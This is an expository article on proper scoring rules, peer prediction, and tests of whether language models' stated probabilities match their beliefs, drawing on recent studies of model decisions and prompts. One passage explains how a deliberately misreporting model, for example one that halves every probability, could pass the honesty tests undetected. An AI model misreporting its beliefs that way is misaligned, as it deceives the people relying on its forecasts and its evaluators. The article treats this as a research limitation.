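# Honest reporting by language models under proper scoring rules and peer prediction

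## What scoring rules and peer prediction pay for

When someone asks a language model how likely an event is, the useful answer is the probability on which the model would itself act. A doctor who asks for a patient's risk of relapse wants that number, not a rounder or safer-sounding one. Statisticians faced the same problem with human forecasters long before language models existed, and they addressed it through the way they paid for forecasts. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster based on her forecast and what later happens, in such a way that she expects to earn the most by stating her true belief. *Peer prediction* attempts the same for questions whose answers nobody can check, by paying one reporter according to how her statement relates to another's. Researchers now apply both methods to language models, in prompts and in training, to find out whether payment makes a model report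 honestly.

A model's *report* is the probability, label, text, or refusal to answer that it gives. Its *belief* is the probability that best accounts for its behaviour, and the report may not match it. Crediting a model with beliefs is an assumption. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) openly assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model, and they call a report honest if it reflects those beliefs.

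### A payment that favours the true belief

A forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate if she is paid the probability she gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, a forecast of 70% for rain earns 0.70 if it rains. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a friend who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. She expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports these probabilities, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

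The *quadratic rule*, also known as the Brier score, removes the temptation by charging the squared gap between report and outcome. Write $r$ for the report, $p$ for the belief, and $x$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The payment is $1-(x-r)^2$. A forecaster with belief $p$ therefore expects

$$E(r)=p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2], \qquad E'(r)=2p(1-r)-2(1-p)r=2(p-r).$$

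The slope is positive when the report $r$ is below the belief $p$ and negative when it is above, so the expected score peaks only at $r=p$. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game that uses this formula. A language model states the probability that another player's report is true, and the program running the game gives it a score of 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the report's truth value.

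Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A rule that always pays nothing is proper but not strictly proper. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the rules' development into a principled way of assessing forecasts to the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. Conventions still differ between authors. Neyman reserves "proper" for the strict kind, and his quadratic charge is twice as large on a yes/no question. The size doesn't change the best report, because a proper rule remains proper when multiplied by any positive number or when any constant is added.

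The other widely used rule is the *logarithmic rule*, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a payment of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.611. The table gives the expected payment for several reports when the belief is 0.7, alongside the naive payment (the probability given to the actual outcome).

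| Report | Naive payment | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

If an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.5 or 0.9 lowers a forecaster's expected score by the same amount under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.9 lowers it more than reporting 0.5 does, and reporting 1 lowers it to minus infinity, because the event fails to happen three times in ten and the forecaster then scores the logarithm of zero.

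The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ sharply for probabilities close to 0 and 1. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.01%. The quadratic rule gives them nearly equal scores of 0.0199 and 0.0002, while the logarithmic rule gives them −4.6 and −9.2. Neyman therefore recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), who introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, point out a drawback of this sensitivity. Small changes in the probability of a rare event can change the expected score considerably, which is a problem if the person being scored judges rare events badly or cannot bear unlimited losses.

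Miller and colleagues point out that, with three or more outcomes, the quadratic rule can give a better score to the forecaster who gave the actual outcome the lower probability. If the first of three outcomes occurs, a forecast of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 receives a penalty of 0.50 (the sum of the squared gaps over all three), while 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 receives only 0.41. Both rules are still strictly proper. Miller and colleagues also cite Jensen and Peterson, who compared the rules in trials with people in 1973 and found essentially no difference between the probabilities they elicited.

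### How little a small misreport costs

Many other proper rules exist, and one kind of graph describes them all. It plots an honest forecaster's expected pay against her belief. Under the quadratic rule this is $1-p(1-p)$, a curve that is highest at the two ends and falls to 0.75 in the middle. A report $r$ fixes one payment for "yes" and another for "no", and the straight line joining them touches the curve at $r$. Someone who believes $p$ but reports $r$ expects to earn the height of that line at $p$. Because the curve bends upward everywhere, the line lies below it except at $r$, so misreporting lowers her expected pay. Savage showed in 1971 that any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule by this construction, and that every strictly proper rule has such a curve.

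The gap between the curve and the line is the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $r$ loses $(r-p)^2$. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the same loss, since it writes the expected Brier score as $-(r-p)^2$ minus a term that does not depend on the report. Because a smooth curve and its tangent separate slowly, the loss is tiny when the report is close to the belief. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.6 loses 0.01.

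Luck on a single question matters far more than that 0.01. A report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not, while a report of 0.6 earns 0.84 or 0.64. The misreport therefore earns 0.13 more in three cases out of ten. With independent questions like this one, a forecaster needs to answer about 340 before the average advantage of honesty exceeds twice its standard error. Paying a hundred times as much raises the advantage from 0.01 to 1, but it magnifies the luck by the same factor. Properness ensures that the honest report has the highest expected score, but it does not determine how strong the incentive to report honestly is.

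### Questions nobody can check

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score reports against, and often none is available. Miller and colleagues give four reasons. There may be no objective fact, as with the "quality" of a product. The fact may be private, like how often an owner's appliance breaks down. The outcome may depend on the report itself, as when a committee member with a veto over admissions can always make her negative rating come true. Or the outcome may arrive too late to serve as an incentive.

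Peer prediction uses another person's report in place of the outcome, and it relies on a model of what people know. Each reporter has a *private signal*, something she has learned about the task that others cannot see, such as her own experience of the product. All reporters also share a *common prior*, meaning that before seeing their signals they agree on how likely each kind of product is and how often each kind gives a good or a bad experience. One person's signal is therefore evidence about other people's signals. Someone who has just had a bad experience should think it somewhat more likely than before that the next customer will have one too.

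In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time, so 65% of all experiences are good. A rater who has had a good experience puts the chance that the next rater will have one at 0.71. After a bad experience, she puts it at 0.54, still above one half. If the scheme pays her simply for agreeing with the next rater, she can therefore expect to earn more by saying "good" even after a bad experience.

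In Miller and colleagues' scheme, the operator instead converts her report of "bad" into the forecast it implies for the next rater (0.54 good, 0.46 bad), then scores that forecast with a proper rule against what the next rater says. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 if she reports her bad experience truthfully. If she says "good", the operator scores her on a forecast of 0.71 good, which she does not believe, and she expects −0.75. She does not need to calculate any of this herself, as long as she trusts the operator to do the updating correctly.

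All of this depends on the next rater being honest. Honest reporting is an *equilibrium* here, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change behaviour, but the same game can have other equilibria. If every rater says "good" regardless of experience, a rater who does the same earns ln 0.71, about −0.34, each time, while one who says "bad" earns ln 0.54, about −0.62. No rater has a reason to switch, so this is also an equilibrium, which theorists call an *uninformative equilibrium* because the reports carry no information. Everyone in it earns more than the average of about −0.63 that raters earn when all are honest.

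Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, name these rival equilibria as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the operator must know the common prior. They also prove that when the operator does not know the prior, no scheme in a large class can guarantee that honesty earns strictly more than a conspiracy in which everybody swaps the labels, calling good products bad and bad ones good. They regard such a conspiracy as unnatural among people because it takes a great deal of coordination.

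The field also grew out of the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec published in 2004, a year before the paper by Miller and colleagues appeared in a journal. The operator doesn't need to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and forecasts how others will answer, and the scheme rewards answers that prove more common than people forecast. As Neyman summarizes the reasoning, a respondent who updates correctly on her own view should expect others to underestimate how common that view is.

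### Two ways of paying a model

A human forecaster can take the money home. With a language model, "payment" means one of two quite different things.

A *stated payment* is a reward that is described in the prompt but does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a medical example. The standard prompt describes a patient and asks for the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" to a clinical question. A second version adds an opening notice, which says that the estimates "will be evaluated according to the Mean Squared Error (MSE) scoring rule", explains that the loss is the squared difference between estimate and outcome, and asks for the model's best estimate. The rest of the prompt is identical, so any change in the answers is a response to the words of the notice.

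A *training reward* is a score that developers use to update a model's weights. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the usual reward for models that reason before they answer. A program compares each answer with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average. This reward ignores how sure the model claims to be, so a correct guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer. The paper proposes having the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adding a proper scoring rule for that confidence to the reward.

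Developers already train language models with a proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. But this training acts on the probabilities the network assigns to the next piece of text, and a percentage that the model writes in a sentence need not match those probabilities.

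The proof of properness assumes, as Miller and colleagues state for their raters, that the person reporting is risk-neutral and maximises expected wealth. This assumption may not hold for a model that only reads about a score, since it may or may not act as though the score mattered to it. A training reward works whether or not the model wants anything, because it changes the weights directly. In that case, the proof describes the best policy that training could reach. The slope $2(p-r)$ shrinks as the report $r$ nears the belief $p$, so the reward has the least effect when the report is almost honest.

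The forecaster must be neutral to risk, because a report of 0.5 always earns 0.75 under the quadratic rule, and a cautious forecaster may prefer that to an honest report of 0.7, which earns 0.79 on average but could earn less. The forecaster must also have no other stake in the report. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by only 0.01, so a very small outside interest can change the report. Finally, the report must not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI whose published forecast of a bank run helps readers decide whether to withdraw their money.

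## How to tell whether a report matches what the model believes

A proper scoring rule makes a model's actual belief its best report, but the score does not show whether the model reported that belief. The score compares the report with the outcome, and an honest forecaster can be wrong. Testing for honesty therefore requires a separate measure of what the model believes.

Suppose a model assesses 100 patients, 60 of whom have a certain disease. If it reports 90% for every patient and also acts as though each one is almost certainly ill, it is badly calibrated but honest. Now suppose it reports 60% for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated, but when asked for yes/no diagnoses it says "yes" for 50 patients, of whom 45 are ill, and "no" for the other 50, of whom 15 are ill. Its diagnoses separate patients with a 90% risk from patients with a 30% risk, and its reports don't show that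 difference. Reports of 90% and 30% would have been just as well calibrated and would have scored 0.85 per patient under the quadratic rule instead of 0.76.

### Four measures of belief

The simplest approach is to give the model its belief. If the prompt describes an urn with ten balls, seven of them red, the probability of drawing a red one is 0.7, and the investigator can compare the model's report with that number. Economists call this an *induced belief*. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) includes a harder problem. A die selects Cage A with probability 0.6 and Cage B with probability 0.4. Cage A holds six balls marked G and four marked N, and Cage B holds the reverse. Seven draws, with each ball replaced, give four Gs and three Ns. The odds on Cage A start at 1.5 to 1. Drawing one more G than N multiplies them by another 1.5, to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. A test of honesty would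 have to elicit that probability, but this prompt only requires the model to name the cage, and the answer "Cage A" shows only that the model gives Cage A a probability of at least one half.

Even then, a model that reports 0.6 may have ignored the draws, which would be a reasoning error rather than a misreport. A model that reports honestly about urns may not do so about patients, where its belief comes from training and it may have picked up a habit of sounding cautious.

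Investigators can also use *token probabilities*, which the network assigns to possible next pieces of text, by asking an ordinary multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of each option. This doesn't depend on how the model describes its confidence in words. But the raw probabilities are often far too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide the log-probabilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by 4.1 to bring them into line with its accuracy. With two options, that turns 99% into about 75%. The correction uses the right answers to a separate set of questions, so the corrected figure partly reflects how often the model is right, which may differ from how confident it is. And if a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final answer mostly reflects the conclusion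 it has already written down.

An investigator can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, which works even when a provider hides the token probabilities. But a model that believes "yes" is 70% likely may answer "yes" every time, because that is the best single answer, and the count would then suggest certainty. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, instead average five stated probabilities, each from a fresh context that mentions no decision or payoff. They also calculate how much disagreement to expect by chance. If single reports vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a new report will typically differ from the average of five by about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. When the prompt mentioned payoffs, the reports of six small models moved by 0.16 to 0.24, even after adjustment for this noise. The average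 is therefore a belief *in a given context*, and it measures stability more than honesty, because a model that always misreports in the same way also has a stable average.

Some of the variation between runs seems to come from real differences in opinion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So an average over runs can describe a belief that the model doesn't hold in any of them.

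Decisions are the measure closest to the definition of belief as the probability that best accounts for behaviour, but they also depend on preferences. A doctor may order a test for a disease she thinks is only 10% likely because she thinks missing it would be much worse than testing unnecessarily. To infer a belief from one decision, an investigator must know how the decision-maker weighs these two errors, and with a language model the investigator usually has to guess.

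### Testing reports against decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* looks for patterns that should hold whatever the model's preferences are. It considers a broad class of nearly rational decision-makers, who form a belief and tend to choose actions with higher expected value, though their choices may be partly random. Their preferences can take any form that depends only on the action and the outcome. If preferences could also depend on the details of each case, they could explain any behaviour, whatever the decision-maker believed. Two consequences follow if such a decision-maker reports its belief truthfully.

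The first is that the action should add no information about the outcome once the report is known. In symbols,

$$a \perp x \mid r,$$

where $a$ is the action, $x$ the outcome and $r$ the report. The decision-maker's choice depends on the case only through its belief, so among cases with the same belief, any remaining variation in its choices is unrelated to the outcome. The model that reported 60% for all 100 patients fails this test. Someone who knows only its reports can do no better than predict 60% throughout, with a mean squared error of 0.24. Someone who also sees its diagnoses can predict 90% and 30%, which cuts the error to 0.15, or by 38%.

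The second is that choices should shift steadily with the report. With two actions, this means that the model says "yes" more often as its reported probability rises. A third option, declining to decide, makes matters less simple, because its share may rise and then fall. Suppose a model declines 20% of the time when it reports 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.8, while its share of "yes" answers goes from 0 to 20% to 70%. The test gives each action $a$ a number $d_a$, for how much better it is when the condition is present than when it is absent, and requires that

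$$\sum_a q_a(r)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(r')\,d_a \quad \text{whenever } r<r',$$

where $q_a(r)$ is the share of action $a$ among cases with report $r$. With 0 for "no", 0.5 for declining and 1 for "yes", the sums are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.825, so this model passes. Since nobody knows the true values of $d_a$, the test searches for values that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups of reports as large as possible. A negative result means that no set of preferences makes the choices fit.

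The experiments covered four medical diagnosis tasks. Two used patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used probability models that an expert in pediatric medicine had built for fever and infant crying. The language models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. For each task, the experimenters sampled 200 cases and ran each five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts so that a model couldn't match its decision to a probability it had already given. The decision prompt asked whether the model could decide, and what it would answer if it had to decide.

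All 16 model-task pairs failed the first test. The table shows the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the action gives about the outcome among cases with the same report, and is zero if it gives none. It also shows how much prediction error falls on average when the action is added to the report, and the number of tasks on which choices shifted strictly with the report.

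| Model | Mutual information, lowest and highest | Average cut in error | Strictly steady shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.05–0.19 | 4.9% | 2 of 4 tasks |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.02–0.22 | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.04–0.21 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.07–0.42 | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The gaps are generally small for the stronger models, but heart disease is an exception, where including the action cut the error by 18% for GPT-5 with minimal effort and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs. Recalibrating the reports did not remove the dependence, as one would expect if the reports never contained the missing information.

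On the second test, nine pairs showed a strict shift and six were consistent with a weak one, in which choices may stay flat but do not move the wrong way. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task violated even the weak condition. The two tests detect different faults. On the crying task, Llama-4 Scout had the clearest shift of all 16 pairs but also the highest mutual information, so its reports strongly guided its choices while leaving out much of the information in those choices.

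A model can fail the first test because of noise, even if it isn't holding anything back. When the experimenters repeated the standard prompt, the probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. Suppose an honest model believes 0.9 about one patient and 0.3 about another, but noise occasionally makes it report 0.6 for both. Its decisions will still distinguish between the two patients. This kind of noise may explain some of the gap.

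The paper also checked whether the reports were consistent with one another as probabilities. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks the model gives with and without another symptom, weighted by how likely it thinks the symptom is. The models' errors on this test were typically much larger than those of a conventional statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

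### What a consistent liar could pass

If a model passes both tests, some nearly rational decision-maker who sincerely held the reported beliefs could have produced exactly the same data. This does not prove that the model is sincere, and the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and go undetected. Little sophistication is needed, because a model that halves every probability, reporting 0.45 when it believes 0.9, passes both tests if it would have passed them by reporting honestly. Its report still carries all the information, and its choices still shift steadily with the report. Since the tests allow any preferences, saying "yes" at a reported 0.45 is treated as evidence of a strong dislike of missed diagnoses.

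To catch that kind of distortion, an investigator has to set the penalty for each error. Yamin and colleagues did this and found that small models, when asked to answer without reasoning, contradicted the probability they gave in the same response in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Such a contradiction could come from a false report or from a failure to apply the penalties.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's belief from many of its decisions and reports. For each of 500 cases in each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments), they collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions from a model. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could be inferred from some of these responses and used to predict the others. For the most capable models,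 this number ranked held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One plainly stated probability had over 90% of the full estimate's predictive power in the best models, and much less in weak ones.

Smolin and Wilder's method partly addresses the halving problem. Some of their prompts told the model to act above a given probability, such as 20%, and others described a bet or a pair of error costs that implied the same threshold. A model that halved its reports would start acting at a reported 10% instead. The strongest model they show switched close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models did not, and often needed a higher probability to act when the choice took the form of a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. This makes it awkward to reward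 such a model by a scoring rule, because its report may point in the right direction while the number itself means little.

### Changing confidence from the inside

All of this evidence is correlational, so a belief and a decision could change together because both respond to something else, such as how hard the question looks. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed a model's confidence directly and checked whether it still answered. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

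In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the experimenters recorded token probabilities and the confidence the models stated in words. In the second, the models could abstain by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence from the first phase predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording, or how easy the answer was to look up. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%.

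In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's internal activity. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which its best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the margin was small. They subtracted the average activity on the second group from that on the first to get a vector. While Gemma worked through 500 other questions, they added this vector to its activity to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction, and 7.0% with the strongest addition. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

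The swing in abstention is convincing evidence that something in that vector controls the behaviour. The 67.1% figure deserves more caution, because its measure of "confidence" includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstains exactly when that option is most probable. The analysis therefore counts the decision itself as part of its cause. The second phase avoids this problem by measuring confidence before abstaining is an option, but its evidence is correlational.

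In the fourth phase, the models were instructed to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the point the instruction specified. With a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

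The study also makes it harder to choose a measure of belief. Token probabilities and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet in all four models each helped predict abstention after accounting for the other. This was true of stated confidence even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, since its behaviour draws on both.

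## Stating a scoring rule in the prompt

The easiest way to apply a scoring rule to a language model is to describe it in the prompt, which takes a sentence or two and needs no access to the weights. It isn't obvious that this should work, because the model gains nothing from a high score. It might respond to the rule anyway, since it has learned from text in which people respond to incentives, and developers train it to follow instructions.

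### An experiment with a rule that rewards exaggeration

The natural way to test whether stating a quadratic scoring rule affects a model's reports is to ask the same questions with and without the rule in the prompt. If the reports don't change, either the model was already honest or it doesn't respond to incentives. To separate these explanations, the experimenter also needs to test a scoring rule under which honesty is a bad strategy.

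The *linear rule* is such a payment. It is the naive payment described earlier, which pays the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With belief $p$ and report $r$, the expected payment is

$$p\,r+(1-p)(1-r)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,r.$$

The slope $2p-1$ does not depend on the report, so the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 in expectation and a report of 1 earns 0.70. A model that maximises the stated payment will therefore report 0 or 1, while one that ignores the payment will not change its report.

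The linear rule also gives a much stronger incentive than the quadratic rule. A model that believes 0.7 but reports 0.6 gains only 0.01 in expected score by correcting its report under the quadratic rule, while a model that honestly reports 0.7 gains 0.12 by reporting 1 instead under the linear rule. If a model responds only weakly to incentives, the response is easier to detect with the linear rule.

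A full experiment would ask the same questions under five conditions: no reward, a fixed reward, the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule and the linear rule. A fixed reward, such as one point for any answer, gives the model no reason to prefer one report over another, so any change in its reports would be a reaction to the mention of a reward and not to the incentive. The logarithmic rule should produce the same reports as the quadratic rule except near 0 and 1. If a model believes an answer has probability 0.98 but reports 1, its expected loss is only 0.0004 under the quadratic rule, but its expected score under the logarithmic rule is minus infinity. A model that responds to the rules should therefore stop reporting 0 or 1 under the logarithmic rule.

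The table shows what four kinds of model would report with a belief of 0.7.

| Condition | Honest, ignores payment | Usually says 0.6, ignores payment | Honest unless paid otherwise | Usually says 0.6, maximises payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fixed payment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Quadratic rule | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
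| Linear rule | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four models give the same report under the quadratic rule as under no payment, and one of those three is not honest. An experimenter can use the linear rule to identify the models that maximise payment, but still needs a separate measure of belief to distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one when both ignore payment.

Reports vary between runs, so the experimenter has to repeat each question under each condition and record both the direction and the size of any change. If single reports vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, five repeats of 200 questions are enough to detect an average shift of about 0.01 towards the extremes. The experimenter should also ask the model, separately, which report would get the highest expected score for someone with a belief of 0.7. A model that answers "0.7" for the linear rule has misunderstood the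 rule, so its failure to exaggerate is not evidence about its motives.

The experiments described below each cover part of this design. None of them includes a logarithmic rule.

### Announcing squared and absolute error

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* comes closest to the full design. It opened its medical questions with one of several notices. One was the squared-error notice described earlier, which states the quadratic rule. Another had nearly the same wording but announced *absolute error*, the size of the gap between report and outcome. Absolute error equals 1 minus the linear payment, so minimising it maximises the linear payment. This notice is therefore a linear-rule control, although the paper presents it as a check on whether reports stay stable across tasks. A third notice told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is and then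 updating on the evidence.

The table gives averages over the four medical tasks. The first column of numbers is the standard deviation of a model's reports when the experimenters repeated the standard prompt. The other columns give the root-mean-square change from the standard prompt under each notice, so increases and decreases both count.

| Model | Repeats of the standard prompt | Squared-error notice | Absolute-error notice | Bayesian notice |
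|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.203 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.266 |

Announcing either scoring rule changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's reports by about as much as repeating the question did. Llama-4 Scout's reports changed more than twice as much. On the diabetes task, its reports varied by only 0.04 between repeats, but announcing the squared-error rule changed them by 0.25.

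The change expected by chance depends on how many reports are averaged, so the standard deviation is not quite the right benchmark. Chance alone would produce a change of about 1.1 times the standard deviation if the experimenters compared single reports with an average of five, but only 0.63 times if they compared two averages of five. The paper describes the calculation in both ways. On the first description, GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's reports did not move more than chance would explain. On the second, the squared-error notice may have shifted them by roughly 0.04 to 0.08. Llama-4 Scout's shift is close to 0.2 either way.

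Under the absolute-error notice, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their reports by 0.06 to 0.11 on this measure. Moving every report to the nearer extreme would have changed them by 0.29 if the reports had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two models evidently did not move most of their reports to 0 or 1, unless most were already close. The reports were probably not insensitive to the prompt, since the Bayesian notice shifted every model's reports further than either scoring rule did.

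Llama-4 Scout's reports changed by almost exactly the same amount under both scoring rules. A model maximising its payment should react differently to the two rules, because one rewards honesty and the other rewards certainty. The most likely explanation is that Llama reacted to what the notices have in common, such as the word "IMPORTANT" and the statement that someone will evaluate the answer. But the two changes could have gone in different directions, and a fixed-payment condition would have tested this explanation better.

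The absolute-error notice is also a weaker control than it could have been. It describes a rule that penalizes honest answers, but it ends with a request for the model's "best probability estimate" and includes no instruction to minimize the loss. A model that would exaggerate to improve its score might still follow that request and answer honestly.

The paper cites an experiment by Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame in which over half of the human subjects also failed a test of whether their probabilities stayed the same when the prize changed. It also notes that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation, which is one reason its main tests assume nothing about the model's preferences.

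### Scoring rules and tips in forecasting prompts

Stating a scoring rule might improve forecasts even if it doesn't reveal much about honesty. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 yes/no questions about events in December 2024 to four models whose training data ended months earlier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They compared a control prompt, which only asked for a probability, with 37 variants. One variant told the model that its forecast would be assessed with a Brier score, and defined that score.

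Another prompt offered a tip of 100 dollars for a "perfect forecast (0% or 100%)", less two dollars for each percentage point short of that, so that a forecast of 50% earned nothing. Taken literally, the payment depends only on the forecast, so a forecast of 63% earns 26 dollars whatever the outcome. If "perfect" instead means "correct", the best-paid forecast is still 0% or 100%. The tip therefore favours extreme forecasts even more bluntly than the linear-rule control does, and a model that maximised it would report only 0% or 100%.

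The table shows how far the average forecast was from 50% under several of the prompts.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 |
| "This is very important to my career" | 13.4 |
| Appeal to the user's personal and professional stakes | 14.2 |
| Brier score described | 14.8 |
| Tip for extreme forecasts | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 |

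The tip moved forecasts in the direction that would earn more money, but only by 2.6 points out of a possible 36.6. Asking the models to reason step by step moved forecasts further, with no reward offered. Mentioning the Brier score moved them by 1.4 points, not much more than the 0.8 points from an appeal to the user's personal stakes, which favours no particular number. Each model gave only one forecast per question under each prompt, so the data don't show how much these averages would vary in a repeat. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the small differences may be real, but they are far smaller than a payment-maximiser would produce.

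Neither prompt improved accuracy. In the main analysis, the Brier score was 0.006 worse than the control with either the scoring-rule prompt or the tip, and neither difference was statistically significant. The Brier score penalizes exaggerated forecasts, so the small loss under the tip is consistent with how little the forecasts moved.

The result for the scoring-rule prompt has a margin of error of about ±0.01, so it rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Suppose a model has well-calibrated beliefs but reports probabilities that are each off from those beliefs by 0.1, and stating the rule makes it report its beliefs exactly. Its Brier score would improve by 0.01, but an effect of that size would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance in this sample, even before correcting for testing 37 prompts. A second study by Schoenegger and colleagues included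 the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini but did not retest the scoring-rule or tipping prompts.

In both this experiment and the medical one, instructions about how to reason changed reports more than descriptions of how the reports would be scored did. These changes were not necessarily improvements. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts furthest from 50% and made the Brier score 0.030 worse, one of only two significant effects in the first study's main analysis. An investigator who sees reports change with the prompt can't assume that they are now closer to the model's belief.

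Researchers now commonly grade language models' forecasts with a proper scoring rule, but it is easy to confuse this with giving the model an incentive. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. They describe the Brier score as aligning incentives with honest reporting, which is correct for a forecaster who knows the rule and wants to score well. If the model doesn't know the rule, or doesn't act on it, a score calculated afterwards can only measure its reports. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt or a habit of following instructions.

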